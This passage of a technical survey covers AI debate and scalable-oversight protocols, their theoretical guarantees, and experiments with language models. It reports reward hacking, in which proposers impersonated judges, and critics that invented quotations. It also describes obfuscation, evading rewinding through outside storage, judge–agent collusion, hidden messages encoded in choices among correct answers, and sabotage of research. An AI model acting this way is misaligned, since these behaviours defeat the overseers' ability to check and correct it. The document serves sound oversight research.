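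The table compares the four protocols. As before, *q* is the width, *d* the depth, *T* the number of steps in the full computation and *K* its sensitivity to errors in the human probabilities.

| Protocol | Who picks the step | Debaters' cost | Judge's queries | Kind of soundness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naive recursion | Critic | The proposer writes *q* × *d* subclaims, but the critic may need unlimited computation to find the false one | One leaf, and up to *d* splits | For each question, if the critic can find the false subclaim |
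| Doubly-efficient debate | Critic | About *T* log *T* with fixed answers, *K*² *T* log *T* with variable ones | One human judgement with fixed answers, about *K*² with variable ones | For each question, even if the proposer has unlimited computation |
| Prover-estimator debate | Proposer | The bound on the estimator's size grows with 2^(3*q*) and ρ²ᵈ⁺² | One leaf and up to *d* splits per debate, for an average advantage of about 1/ρᵈ⁺¹ | On average over many questions, with an estimator fitted to the proposer |
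| Sampling protocol | Critic, by weighted draw | The proposer writes *q* × *d* subclaims and the critic solves *d* linear programs per debate | About 4.6 × ρᵈ leaves for a 99% chance of catching a lie, and up to *d* splits for each leaf | For each question, against any proposer |

The first two protocols need only one decision from the judge because the critic has already found the error. The other two work even if the critic hasn't found it, but they require the judge to decide extra debates.

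### How few bits a verifier has to read

*Debate is efficient with your time* measures the judge's work by the number of bits read. For a yes-or-no function, Brown-Cohen and colleagues define the **debate query complexity** as the smallest number of bits a verifier must read, from the input and transcript together, in a debate that the honest side can always win. The verifier stands for the judge and may choose each bit after seeing the previous ones. The transcript can be any length, since unread bits don't count.

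Suppose a logic circuit with 1,048,576 gates computes the function. The proposer writes down the value of every gate. If the final output is wrong, at least one gate has a value that doesn't follow from its two inputs, and the critic names one such gate. The verifier reads 20 bits to learn which gate it is, then three more for the gate's value and its two inputs. In general, the verifier needs at most log₂(*s*) + 3 bits for a circuit of *s* gates. The game in which the debaters work down through AND and OR gates gives a second limit of the circuit's depth plus one, which can be lower for shallow circuits.

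The same trick also reduces the judge's work. If the judge has a complicated procedure for deciding who won from a long transcript, the proposer can write out every step of that procedure, and the critic can name the first step it thinks is wrong. The verifier then checks only that step. This turns any debate with a polynomial-time judge into one in which the verifier reads a number of bits proportional to log *n*, where *n* is the length of the input.

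Brown-Cohen and colleagues also prove the converse. Across all the values the bits could take, a verifier that reads *b* bits one after another can look at fewer than 2ᵇ different places. If *b* grows only with log *n*, the debaters can leave out everything the verifier could never read and keep the debate to polynomial length. Together, the two halves of the proof show that the functions with logarithmic query complexity are exactly those in PSPACE/poly, so a verifier can settle anything an efficient debate can settle by reading only O(log *n*) bits. PSPACE/poly is the class of problems a computer can solve with polynomial memory and a hint of polynomial length that can depend only on the input's length.

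Counting places also gives a lower limit. If the answer depends on every bit of the input, the verifier must be able to reach all *n* of them, which takes at least log₂ *n* reads. Even a randomized verifier that may be wrong a third of the time needs at least log₂ *n* − 3. A much higher limit would be hard to prove for any particular problem. A proof that a problem in NP needs log₂ *n* + 6 reads would also show that circuits for it need at least 8*n* gates, and the best such result Brown-Cohen and colleagues know of for an explicit problem is about 5*n*.

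They conclude that for an input of a million bits, the judge needs only around 20 reads, however complex the problem is. Twenty is the lower limit. The upper limit depends on the judge's procedure, and is 63 if that procedure needs *n*³ gates. Both figures are tiny, and most of the bits read only tell the judge where to look, so a person doing the same job would follow one reference and check one step.

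How much human time this saves is less clear. The theorem assumes debaters with unlimited computing power, so the critic always knows where the error is. The proposer also has to write out the judge's procedure gate by gate, and nobody can do that for a human judge. Brown-Cohen and colleagues leave open what happens when the debaters have limited computation, when the verifier is an opaque system such as a language model, and when the debate has to consult human judgement. Their logarithmic bound doesn't conflict with the bound of about ρᵈ questions that Li and colleagues proved, because the critic in Li and colleagues' setting can learn whether a leaf is true only by asking the human-judgement oracle, and its questions count along with the judge's.

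### Checking one model with random samples

A judge who has to take random samples anyway may not need a critic. Chen and colleagues leave the critic out in their 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning paper. Their proofs involve only a proposer, which may lie, and a verifier, which is mostly a computer program. People are needed only when the verifier queries the human-judgement oracle.

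No such method can work for every computation. Chen and colleagues cite a 2025 proof of this by Barbara, Chiesa and Guan. The contract with 1,000 passages, which passes only if people approve all of them, illustrates why. If the answer for one passage gives no information about the others, a proposer can lie about a single passage, and a verifier with no critic to point out the lie has to ask about nearly all 1,000.

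Chen and colleagues therefore require the computation to be **ε-robust**, meaning its output stays the same if at most a fraction ε of the oracle's answers are wrong. In the tree with three levels of votes, changing the conclusion takes at least 4,913 wrong leaves out of 970,299, so ε is about 0.5%.

Their most economical protocol for robust computations works like this:

1. The proposer carries out the entire computation and records every question to the oracle with its answer.
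2. It commits to this record with a Merkle tree, so that it can't change an entry later.
3. It gives a short cryptographic proof that it knows a record which matches the commitment and leads to the claimed output. The method for this proof comes from a 1992 paper by Kilian.
4. The verifier picks 2/ε entries at random, and the proposer reveals them. The verifier puts each question to the oracle and accepts only if every answer matches.

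If the claimed output is wrong, robustness implies that more than a share ε of the recorded answers are wrong. Each random pick then finds a wrong answer with probability above ε, so all 2/ε picks miss with probability below *e*⁻², or about 14%. For the tree of votes, 2/ε is 395. Reducing the chance of a miss to 1% takes about 900 human judgements, compared with 293 in the sampling protocol. Li and colleagues relate the two conditions by explaining that robustness corresponds to giving every answer the same weight. The verifier therefore uses many of its picks on papers that the proposer never counted as support, which the weighted draw skips.

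The theorem for this protocol limits the verifier to on the order of 1/ε oracle queries and a constant number of rounds. The verifier's running time grows with 1/ε and the length of the input, but hardly at all with the length of the computation. The guarantee holds only against a proposer limited to polynomial time, because a more powerful one could break the cryptography.

Chen and colleagues also have a version without cryptography, which is safe against a proposer with unlimited computation. In this version, the verifier's time also grows with the depth of the circuit multiplied by the number of wrong answers the computation tolerates, which is 4,912 in the tree of votes. If some questions depend on earlier answers, the proposer sends a checksum for each level of questions, and both the number of queries and the verifier's time grow with the number of levels.

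A third protocol doesn't require the computation to be robust, but it does require the oracle's answers to follow a low-degree polynomial over a finite field. The proposer commits to a polynomial *G* that encodes all its questions and a polynomial *F* that encodes all the answers, and proves that the computation gives the claimed output with these questions and answers. The verifier then picks a random point *u*, asks for *G*(*u*) and *F*(*u*), and makes a single query to check that the oracle's answer to *G*(*u*) is *F*(*u*). One random test is enough because two different low-degree polynomials agree at only a few points, so if *F* were wrong anywhere, it would be wrong at almost every point.

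The random point usually doesn't correspond to a real question that a person could answer. Chen and colleagues have databases in mind, since a standard construction extends any table of yes-or-no entries to a low-degree polynomial. The polynomial's value at a random point generally depends on the whole table, so the verifier needs a trusted source that can compute it.

None of these protocols needs a truthful or equally able opponent, but they require more of the proposer. Here it has to predict all 970,299 human answers, whereas in the sampling protocol it writes only 297 subclaims per debate and leaves most of the tree unwritten. The predictions also have to be extremely accurate, because a proposer that honestly mispredicts 1% of the answers passes all 395 tests only about 2% of the time. Scattered mistakes at that rate would hardly ever change the outcome of the votes, but the verifier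 can't tell them apart from 4,913 carefully placed lies.

The verifier also needs an exact description of the computation before the proof starts, whereas the proposer in a debate can build the tree during the debate. Chen and colleagues list checking work that people don't know how to do themselves as an open problem, and the need to check such work is one of the main reasons for wanting scalable oversight.

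### Rewinding the model

The proposer in these proofs is an AI model, so whoever controls the computers it runs on can save its state, ask it a question, then restore the saved state and ask another, with the model having no memory of the first. Guan, Kalai and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Scalable Oversight via Rewinding*, use this ability to replace the cryptography. Cross-examination in the physics debates relied on the same idea, but there the opponent asked the questions.

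As before, the proposer carries out the computation and fixes a record of it, including all the oracle's answers. It encodes the record with an error-correcting code, so that the encodings of any two different records differ in many places. This lets the verifier test the record by reading a few symbols. The proposer never sends the whole record. To read each symbol, the verifier restores the proposer to its state just after it fixed the record and asks for that symbol alone.

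A liar could try to adjust its answers to the verifier's questions, for example by giving one version of the record when asked about the votes and another when asked about the papers. Rewinding prevents this because the liar doesn't know what else the verifier has asked, so its replies are the same as if it had written the whole record down in advance. Guan and colleagues prove that a liar has no better chance of success this way than if the verifier held a written copy.

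The main theorem applies to any ε-robust computation whose questions to the oracle are short. The verifier reads the description of the computation once and can then check the results for many inputs. An honest proposer always convinces the verifier, while a dishonest one succeeds with probability at most 1/3 per run, even with unlimited computation. Repeating the run makes this probability as small as desired. For the tree of votes, one run takes 354 human judgements.

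The next table compares the single-model proofs, leaving out constant and logarithmic factors. The input has *n* bits and the output has *m* bits. The computation has *S* gates and depth *D*, and makes *ℓ* oracle queries on *L* levels that depend on one another.

| Proof | Oracle queries | Verifier's time | Proposer's time | What it relies on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robust, without cryptography | *L*/ε | *L* × (ε*ℓD* + 1/ε + *n*) | Polynomial in *S* | Robustness |
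| Robust, with cryptography | 1/ε | 1/ε + *n* | Polynomial in *S* | Robustness, and a proposer that can't break a hash function |
| Polynomial oracle | 1 | *n* | Polynomial in *S* | A low-degree oracle, and a proposer that can't break the commitments |
| Rewinding | 1/ε | *n* + *m* + 1/ε, after reading the circuit once | Proportional to *S*, plus 1/ε | Robustness, and full control over the proposer's memory |

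Rewinding therefore removes the need for both the truthful opponent and the cryptographic assumptions, but the verifier must be able to erase everything the proposer has learned since the saved state. Guan and colleagues stress that soundness fails if a cheating proposer has outside storage that the verifier doesn't rewind. An agent that can write to a file, send a message or leave a note on a website could use it to keep track of the questions. The saved state must also include the source of the model's random choices.

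Guan and colleagues tested the protocol on a task based on the digit experiment from the 2018 debate paper. As in that experiment, the oracle was an image classifier that saw six pixels at a time. The computation ran the classifier on many random selections of pixels from one image and checked whether most of its answers supported a given digit. As the number of selections rose from 256 to about 67 million, the verifier's median number of queries stayed between 74 and 80, and a lie had about a one-in-a-trillion chance of succeeding.

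In the largest case, the verifier took 1.9 milliseconds, while running the computation directly took 16. Running it directly was faster below about seven million selections, but both methods looked up the classifier's answers in a table, which takes almost no time. If each answer came from a person or a large model, the verifier would be faster even with far fewer selections. The proposer took about 60 times as long as running the computation directly.

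Guan and colleagues acknowledge that this was an easy test. They chose 50 images where the vote clearly favoured the right digit. Anyone can also estimate a majority by sampling about 80 answers directly, without a proposer or a proof. The protocol is useful only when the computation does something more complicated with the answers than count them, or uses them to choose the next questions, and the test included neither.

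In a second test, Guan and colleagues replaced the commitments in Flock, a leading cryptographic proof system, with rewinding. This made the proposer roughly twice as fast on an ordinary computation that involved no human judgement. Part of the gain comes from weaker security settings, which are enough here because the verifier sees every attempt. In a normal cryptographic proof, a dishonest proposer can keep trying in private until a version passes. The timings leave out the time taken to save and restore the proposer. If the proposer were a large language model, each restore would require copying its state, and the protocol restores it before every read.

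### When a critic still saves work

For robust computations, the judge does not need a second model. The sampling protocol comes close to showing this within debate, because its critic can be an ordinary program. The judge's workload is of the same order of magnitude in both cases, a few hundred decisions for the tree of votes.

Fragile arguments, such as the one for the contract with 1,000 passages, are different. If a critic can read the contract and predict what people would say about each passage, the judge has to make only one decision instead of nearly 1,000. The critic has to do all the reading, as in doubly-efficient debate, but its time is usually much cheaper than a person's.

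A capable critic can also object to how the proposer set up the argument, for instance by pointing out the thirty papers missing from the list. A program that draws subclaims at random would never detect this omission. In the single-model proofs, people have to describe the computation correctly beforehand, because the proof only shows that the proposer carried it out as described.

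## What happens when language models play these roles?

The theorems show that good strategies exist for the debaters, but experiments are needed to test whether training finds them. Guan and Hou ran what they describe as the first end-to-end test of prover-estimator debate with language models, and neither model learned its role. Other teams have had more success with simpler debates, in which a critic comments on the whole answer and nobody splits the argument into subclaims.

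### Prover-estimator debate with small models

Guan and Hou used QuALITY, a set of multiple-choice questions about passages often several thousand words long. The proposer claimed that one answer was right and split this claim into subclaims. The estimator, which also had the passage, gave each subclaim a probability, and the proposer picked one to split further. Two commercial models, GPT-5 mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash, replaced the human judge and decided each subclaim that wasn't split further by a majority vote over several checks.

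Both debaters started as copies of a Llama model with one billion parameters. In every round of training, the researchers adjusted the estimator to lower its Brier score, the squared difference between its probability for a subclaim and the truth (1 or 0). In every fifth round, they also trained the proposer by reinforcement learning, rewarding it for finding subclaims where the estimator was wrong and for splits that led to right answers.

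Over about 100 rounds, the estimator's accuracy stayed near 60% and its Brier score kept fluctuating. The proposer's average reward was mostly negative, and its behaviour hardly changed from that of the untrained model. Versions with three and eight billion parameters did no better, and the larger one took four days to run 120 rounds. In a sample debate from the three-billion-parameter model, the subclaims had little to do with the claims they were meant to support, and the estimator gave all of them probabilities near 50%.

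Guan and Hou conclude that the failure is structural because incentives that work at equilibrium aren't necessarily learnable by gradient-based training, but their results don't establish this. The proposer barely changed, so it hadn't settled into any equilibrium. The failure could also have simpler causes. The models were small, the trees were shallow, the verdicts on leaves were noisy, and nothing stopped the proposer from writing irrelevant subclaims, which the theory rules out by assuming an agreed aggregator.

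The estimator's failure is more informative than the proposer's because its task should have been easier than in the original protocol. There, the estimator would have to learn from the proposer's gains and losses. Here, it learned directly from labels for which subclaims were true, and it still didn't produce reliable probabilities.

The researchers planned to compare the protocol with a single model that answers directly, and with a recursive debate in which a challenger picks the step. They report no results for either comparison, only for debates between untrained models. They also didn't measure obfuscation, so the experiment can't show whether the protocol prevents it.

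### Training against a critic

A much larger experiment succeeded with a simpler debate. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) studied reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF), in which a language model's verdicts supply the reward, in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*. A proposer solved a competition-style mathematics problem, a critic wrote a short critique, and a judge decided whether the final answer was right. One Gemini 2.5 Flash-class model learned both debating roles, and the weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite judged without any training. The judge voted eight times on each debate. The proposer's reward was the share of votes in its favour, and the critic's reward was the remaining share.

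The team used the correct answers only to measure the results, except in a comparison run that rewarded correct answers directly. With the judge alone, the proposer's accuracy on new problems peaked at 72.6%. It reached 74.7% with a critic and 77.3% in the comparison run. Debate therefore closed about 45% of the gap between the judge alone and direct reward.

The difference grew as training continued. Without a critic, the proposer's reward kept rising while its accuracy fell, because it was learning to fool the judge. About 30% of the way through training, some 90% of its solutions contained text impersonating the judge or the critic. The judge's written assessments shrank from 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial. With a critic, impersonation didn't become common, and accuracy stayed near its peak. This stability matters more than the two extra percentage points, because developers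 without an answer key can't tell when to stop training.

However, the critic did not become honest. Under one version of its instructions, it was supposed to confirm correct solutions, but it got more reward for attacking them, and late in training it rarely conceded. It pointed out steps the proposer had skipped, but it also quibbled about the problem's wording. In early trials without a word limit, it won on almost every problem by writing at length. Limits of up to 150 words prevented this but left less room to explain a subtle mistake.

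Kenton and colleagues also weakened the judge by turning off its private reasoning and limiting its verdict to fewer than fifty words. The critic then invented quotations and accused the proposer of misreading the problem. Letting the proposer reply brought its accuracy almost back to its level with the normal judge. In another trial, the critic learned from the correct answers to tell right solutions from wrong ones. But when its reward depended on convincing the judge of the truth, it improved only slowly. A critic can therefore identify a wrong solution and still lose, even without obfuscation, because it can't persuade the judge.

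These debates never narrowed the dispute to one step. The judge ruled on the final answer and was told to ignore whether the reasoning was sound, so a judge that spotted a false step might still have to solve the problem itself. Kenton and colleagues acknowledge that this gives up part of debate's theoretical advantage.

In another experiment, the proposer worked without a critic and had to write its solutions in short numbered steps. Accuracy peaked lower than in the ordinary runs and then fell quickly, perhaps because following the format took effort away from the mathematics. Recursive protocols require much more structure than numbered steps, so they may have to overcome a similar loss of accuracy.

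One possible remedy for a dishonest critic is to check its objections too. *DeepSeekMath-V2* (Shao et al., 2025) trains a proof writer against a verifier and also checks the verifier's criticisms.

### What a critic adds without training

Most earlier experiments only tested whether reading a debate helps a judge. Khan and colleagues found in 2024 that it does when the debaters can quote from a passage the judge can't see. According to *Replicating Increased Truthfulness with AI Debate*, they also found that judges became more accurate as the debaters became more persuasive. Kenton and colleagues found weak or no gains that same year when the judge could see all the material. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* suggests that some of the earlier gains came from retrieving evidence rather than from better checking. Kirchner and colleagues, also in 2024, trained provers to write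 solutions that a small verifier could evaluate, but they aimed for readable reasoning rather than a true conclusion.

In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal withheld no information from the judge and let the critic agree or disagree with the proposer's answer. They used 976 programming problems and 120 visual logic puzzles, with five pairings of a stronger debater and a weaker judge. They mainly compared debate with consultancy, in which the proposer defends its answer without a critic. They scored the judges with macro-F1, which gives equal weight to performance on right and wrong answers.

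In three pairings, the critic raised this score by 14 to 16 points under the main set of instructions, mostly because judges accepted fewer wrong answers. In the other two, it made no measurable difference. The critics in those two were no better than the judge at recognising wrong answers, and the judge tended to summarise their objections instead of checking them. The researchers say that five pairings are too few to establish a general rule. But the result suggests checking, before any training run, whether the critic classifies answers better than the judge and whether the judge verifies the critic's claims.

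In *Debate with self-play best-of-N optimization* (2026), the research group Arcadia Alignment looked for a way to predict the effects of training with less computation. For each question, a model wrote 50 solutions, 50 critiques of every solution and, in longer debates, 20 rebuttals to every critique. The researchers then simulated training by favouring the solutions, critiques and rebuttals that did best with the judge. When they selected the proposer's solutions this way without a critic, its answers to some programming problems became less accurate even as it convinced the judge more often. Adding a critic removed this effect.

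Arcadia Alignment found no clear further gain from selecting stronger critiques, whereas Kenton and colleagues concluded that training the critic along with the proposer was essential. In their early trials, a fixed critic did no better than no critic. The results may differ because training can produce a trick that works on the judge across thousands of questions, while choosing among samples for one question can't. Arcadia Alignment names this as a limitation and adds that its method can't detect small benefits from stronger critiques, because it draws on a fixed pool of solutions and critiques for each question, and its estimates get noisier the more heavily it favours the strongest ones.

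The group next wants to study protocols that split problems into subclaims, but its method becomes expensive as debates get longer. With one rebuttal, it takes about 52,500 responses and $500 per question, and every further turn multiplies the number of responses.

### The theorists' advice and what has come of it

Brown-Cohen and Irving suspect that prover-estimator debate is too restrictive to train exactly as written. In the 2026 paper, Brown-Cohen and colleagues therefore recommend keeping its main features. The debaters should have different roles, and the critic should state its uncertainty as probabilities and get several training updates for each one the proposer gets. They also suggest keeping the per-round consistency reward and letting the proposer choose where the debate goes next.

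All four recent experiments used different roles, but they followed the rest of the advice unevenly.

| Experiment | Splits into subclaims | Probabilities from the critic | How the critic improves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guan and Hou | Yes, often incoherent | Yes | Five updates for each proposer update |
| Kenton and colleagues | No | No | Together with the proposer, in one shared model |
| Arcadia Alignment | No | No | By selection among critiques of each solution |
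| *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* | No | No, only "agree" or "disagree" | No training |

The advice about updates is hard to follow when one model plays both roles, because every update to the critic also changes the proposer. Two separate models avoid this but take twice the memory. Kenton and colleagues checked whether their debaters had stopped improving by matching each against slightly earlier and later versions of its opponent. Win rates were fairly stable after about 40% of training. The guarantee at a Stackelberg equilibrium requires the critic to be close to its best possible strategy, which stable win rates don't establish. The trial with correct answers showed that the critic could learn to recognise errors more accurately than it did in ordinary debates.

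Researchers have two practical ways to get probabilities from a language model. They can read off the likelihood it assigns to "true" as its next word, or ask it many times and count the answers. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest that both debaters could go through an argument and say whether each step seems true, so that researchers can compare the debaters' probabilities.

Both methods cause problems for the full protocol. Asking about one subclaim at a time gives separate probabilities, which don't show that exactly one of four intervals contains a factor. Asking for all the answers at once, many times over, captures such links, but estimating probabilities by counting the answers adds random error. If the right probability for a subclaim is 75%, an estimate from 100 samples is off by about 3.5 percentage points on average. A proposer that has the right figure can bet on the difference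 and gain about 0.035 per debate, while an honest proposer is guaranteed only 1/256, or about 0.004, with ρ = 4 and three levels. Reducing the gain from sampling error to 0.004 takes about 8,000 samples per subclaim.

### Testing for obfuscation

Irving said in the discussion of his and Brown-Cohen's 2025 announcement that later experiments had lacked the statistical power to detect the obfuscation seen in the 2020 human trials. He wanted datasets designed to provoke it. Barnes preferred well-trained human judges who engage deeply with each debate, and a demanding standard such as reaching the right answer very reliably. She argued that an experiment looking only for a statistically significant improvement needs many examples, which then have to be cheap and shallow.

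According to Buhl and colleagues, obfuscation would show up in the results as an argument that is accepted in the debate but that a full expansion of the tree would show to be false. To detect this, the experimenters must know which subclaims are false, but the debaters must not be able to work it out. Large numbers with secret factors meet this condition. For example, the experimenters could make eight numbers, some the product of two large primes and some the product of three, and tell both models only how many of each kind there are. If four of the eight have two prime factors, both models can infer that "most of these numbers have exactly two prime factors" is false, but neither can identify which of the proposer's answers is wrong.

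The experimenters would then need to measure:

- how confident each model is, when asked privately, that the main claim is false
- how often each can name a false subclaim, compared with guessing
- how much the proposer earns by defending the false claim, compared with an honest proposer defending a true one.

Obfuscation succeeds if both models can recognize that the claim is false, neither can locate the error more often than by guessing, and lying still gets at least as much reward as honesty. Without measuring the first two conditions, researchers couldn't tell obfuscation from a critic's failure to understand the question. The estimator in Guan and Hou's experiment may have been such a critic, since its probabilities were near 50%.

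A test of debate also needs a dishonest proposer that keeps giving wrong answers throughout training. Kenton and colleagues instructed some proposers to give wrong answers, but these proposers learned during training to ignore the instruction because right answers received more reward. A harder test would reward one proposer only when the judge accepts a wrong answer. *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Mechanisms* (2025) offers a suitable metric, the agent score difference, which measures how much a protocol favours truth-telling over deception.

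### Testing for stability

The guarantees for prover-estimator debate and the sampling protocol both depend on ρ, so an experiment should vary it. Suppose every claim needs more than half of its eight subclaims to be true. If all eight are true, four would have to be wrong to change the result, and ρ = 2. If only five are true, one wrong subclaim is enough, and ρ = 5. A tree with two levels has 72 subclaims, few enough for the experimenters to know the truth of each. If the agreed limit matches the argument, the theory gives these minimum figures:

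| | ρ = 2 | ρ = 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Honest proposer's average reward in prover-estimator debate | 1/8 | 1/125 |
| Chance that a false claim loses one debate under the sampling protocol | 1/4 | 1/25 |

The second row is much easier to test. In Li and colleagues' protocol, an ordinary program can play the critic for a majority vote, so researchers could test existing models without training a critic. The first row requires an estimator fitted to the proposer. To check the fit, researchers could freeze the proposer, keep training the estimator, and see how far the proposer's reward falls. A large fall would mean that the earlier reward was weak evidence of honesty.

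Artificial votes can't show how often real questions have stable arguments. To measure that, researchers would have to let a trained proposer write its own splits for questions with known answers, calculate ρ at each split, and count how many true claims stay within the agreed limit. They would also have to count how often the proposer can answer all the subclaims.

Guan and Hou recommend building up to the full game in stages. Researchers should first confirm that the verdicts on leaves are reliable, using claims that a program can check. They should then collect coherent splits, train the estimator alone until its probabilities are accurate, and keep it fixed while the proposer learns. They should add hidden flaws only after both models can learn together on ordinary questions.

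The choice of judge also matters. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) warns that a weak model may reason too poorly to provide a useful reward, whereas hiding information from a capable judge leaves its reasoning intact. Results with model judges may also not apply to human judges. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) reports such a difference, though its debaters had to defend assigned sides and couldn't concede.

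A fair comparison also has to account for computing power. When Arcadia Alignment gave the proposer extra thinking time equal to the length of a full debate, debate still did better on programming problems and logic puzzles, but extra thinking did better on formal proofs. In the discussion of the 2025 announcement, Pfau said he expects models trained on checkable tasks to apply much of what they learn to questions whose answers are harder to check, such as which experiment to run next. He thinks the practical value of debate depends on the resources needed to make that transfer more reliable.

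## What can go wrong even if the guarantees hold?

A soundness theorem limits what a proposer can gain from answers that people would reject if they checked the whole argument tree. A company that wants to deploy an AI agent needs the broader assurance that the agent won't cause serious harm. Buhl and colleagues set out what would have to be true to get from the theorem to that conclusion, using a safety case, which is a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use.

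Their imagined agent does AI research inside the company that built it. It works in a datacentre with no outside connection for perhaps twelve hours at a time, on a question that would take a person a week or two. It then sends out something like a research paper, and the company resets the datacentre. The danger they examine most closely is sabotage, such as faked data or hidden bugs in research code. Their argument rests on four claims:

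1. Training has brought both debaters close to an equilibrium of the debate game.
2. At any such equilibrium, the agent is wrong at most a small fraction of the time.
3. That fraction stays small after deployment.
4. An agent that is wrong so rarely can't cause unacceptable harm.

The debate theorems bear mainly on the second claim but don't fully establish it. They show that debate gives about the same answers as a process that would take too much work to run, in which the debaters write out the whole argument tree and people judge every leaf. Somebody still has to show that this process would give true answers.

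True answers may not be enough either. In the talk *Empirical Progress on Debate*, Michael rejects some people's argument that a truthful model solves the whole alignment problem because one can ask it what the right thing to do is. Buhl and colleagues leave open how far honesty in answering questions carries over to an agent's actions.

### When judges share a mistake

Random mistakes by human judges mostly cancel out over many debates, but mistakes that most people make do not. Suppose a debate about a pull request ends with judges deciding whether a program that adds 0.1 and 0.2 gets exactly 0.3. In most programming languages it doesn't, because the computer rounds these numbers to store them as binary fractions. If each judge has a 20% chance of getting this wrong, a majority of 15 judges is wrong only 0.4% of the time. If 80% of judges share the misconception, the majority is wrong 99.6%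 of the time. Training then rewards code that relies on the mistake and penalizes a critic that points it out.

Training can also make such mistakes more common. A proposer gets more reward when a debate ends on a question that people get wrong in its favour, so it may learn to steer debates towards such questions. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026) makes a similar point about research by AI agents, where optimisation shifts the mistakes towards those that human reviewers are least likely to catch.

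Past experiments may overstate how well human judges perform. In *Confirmation Bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026) reanalysed earlier work in which simple oversight methods seemed to succeed. They found that the evaluators probably did well partly because they had knowledge the models lacked, an advantage that shrinks as models improve.

Irving's *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight* (2025) proposes a partial remedy. It assumes that judges are wrong on at most a fraction ε of questions, but that nobody knows which ones. The critic may therefore mark up to a fraction ε of the questions. If the debate reaches a marked question, the critic answers it in place of the judge. If the proposer still wins, its argument doesn't depend on any small set of human judgements.

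In the example, the critic could mark all questions about rounding. A proposer whose code needs 0.1 + 0.2 to equal 0.3 would then lose, while a proposer that avoids rounding by counting money in whole pence could still win. If both sides have unlimited computation, the proposer can win exactly when some argument for its answer survives an ε-fraction of errors. Irving is less sure what happens when the debaters' computation is limited.

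The set of marked questions would be far too long to write down. Instead, as in cross-examination, Irving uses a copy of the critic, saved before the debate and restored for each query, to decide whether a question is marked. The judge can test the copy on a random sample of questions to check that it doesn't mark too many. But the copy has to work out in advance which judgements will matter, and that could be very hard. Irving doesn't know how to let it decide gradually as the debate moves down the tree.

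It also matters which questions the fraction refers to. If people are wrong about 1% of the questions they normally answer, a trained proposer might steer every debate to questions in that 1%. Researchers could instead record the questions that trained debaters reach and define the fraction over those. But these questions may be strange, and a low error rate on ordinary questions is no evidence that people answer strange ones well.

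A commenter on Irving's post pointed out that an honest proposer could also lose. The questions that bear on one pull request are a tiny fraction of all questions, so a critic that knows the topic could mark all of them. The commenter also asked how anyone could measure ε without right answers to compare with. One reply was to give some questions to larger teams of experts with more time. Another was to raise ε until debate stops being useful for the task and then lower it a little, which sets ε by whether debate stays useful rather than by what is safe.

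In practice, a model that imitates human judges would decide most debates, so the safety case also needs evidence that this model adds no systematic errors of its own. Buhl and colleagues consider whether the judge model might deliberately misreport what people would say, perhaps in collusion with the agent.

### Harmful choices among correct answers

There are many correct ways to write the same pull request, and a reward for correctness gives the proposer no reason to prefer one over another. Pfau and Irving (2025), in *Unexploitable search*, warn that a model with aims of its own could choose a version that makes a later attack easier, or use its choices to send a message. If 1,000 versions would all win the debate, choosing one can convey about ten bits. A hundred pull requests can then carry about 1,000 bits, enough for a 125-character message to a later copy of the model. The proposer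 has similar freedom in how it words and divides its subclaims, and Brown-Cohen and colleagues list this as a problem that prover-estimator debate leaves for later work.

Pfau and Irving also describe a model that advises researchers on which experiments to run. Each piece of advice is sound, but the model consistently fails to mention things the researchers have overlooked. A commenter replied that debate could handle this case, because a critic could name the omission and the judge would prefer the fuller advice. That works if people can recognise the problem once someone explains it, but not if the explanation is much harder to find than the bad advice, or if the harm builds up over many steps that each look reasonable.

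One remedy is to make the model choose at random among good solutions. But the model can satisfy a simple reward for variety by renaming variables while leaving a security hole in place. Another method computes a hash of *k* bits for each solution and accepts only solutions whose hash is all zeros. This removes about *k* bits of freedom, but finding an acceptable solution takes about 2ᵏ attempts. A few hundred lines of code can offer thousands of bits of freedom, so the method is infeasible for programs of that length.

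Pfau and Irving propose a game instead:

1. The critic secretly chooses a test for some property that might be harmful.
2. The proposer writes a solution without seeing the test.
3. If the test doesn't flag the solution, the proposer wins.
4. If it does, the critic wins if it can write a solution of similar quality that the test doesn't flag.

The proposer's best strategy is to spread its choices over many good solutions, because it has no information about what the critic will test for. The analysis assumes that every harmful solution has a harmless neighbour that scores about as well, such as the same code without the security hole. Under this assumption, and with unlimited computation, at least half of the proposer's solutions are harmless at equilibrium.

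A guarantee of one half is too weak when a single security hole could do great damage. The commenter objected that the game might even push a well-behaved proposer towards harmful solutions, since the critic could choose tests that flag harmless ones. The reply was that a proposer forced to vary its choices would at least struggle to pursue the same hidden aim across many tasks. According to the same reply, making harmful solutions rare would require a much stronger assumption, which probably fails for security holes in code.

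The commenter preferred to penalize the model for departing from what a person would write. This discourages actions that would look odd from a human, but it may also limit the model to human ability, and it requires fresh samples of human work. One could test the game by training a model to imitate insecure code, having it play, and measuring how quickly the rate of security holes returns to normal.

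### True statements that mislead

Suppose a debate is about whether a bridge is unsafe, and the proposer is also trying to convince the judge that neglected maintenance caused the damage. The bridge is unsafe, so the proposer can win honestly with many selections of evidence, and it chooses the one that repeatedly suggests poor maintenance. Holland and colleagues use this example to explain a general model in which a debater has a task objective, such as winning, and a latent objective that the debate isn't meant to settle. The debater pursues the latent objective as far as it can while keeping an acceptable chance of winning.

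They analyse this in doubly-efficient debate with variable human answers, where the proposer states a probability for each entry in a long transcript. To encode a hidden yes or no, the proposer adds a small amount Δ to every probability for "yes" and subtracts Δ for "no". With *K* = 1, where the judge tolerates errors below 1/600, a Δ below 1/2,400 leaves the proposer's chance of winning within about 1.3 percentage points of the probability that the computation itself gives.

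Each entry then reveals almost nothing about the hidden answer, but the transcript as a whole can reveal a lot. Similarly, the number of tosses needed to notice that a coin is slightly biased grows as 1/Δ². In a transcript of *T* steps, the information revealed grows at least in proportion to Δ²*T* until it levels off. With a shift of 1/2,400, it takes on the order of six million steps to reveal a lot. The theorem assumes that no entry is nearly certain beforehand.

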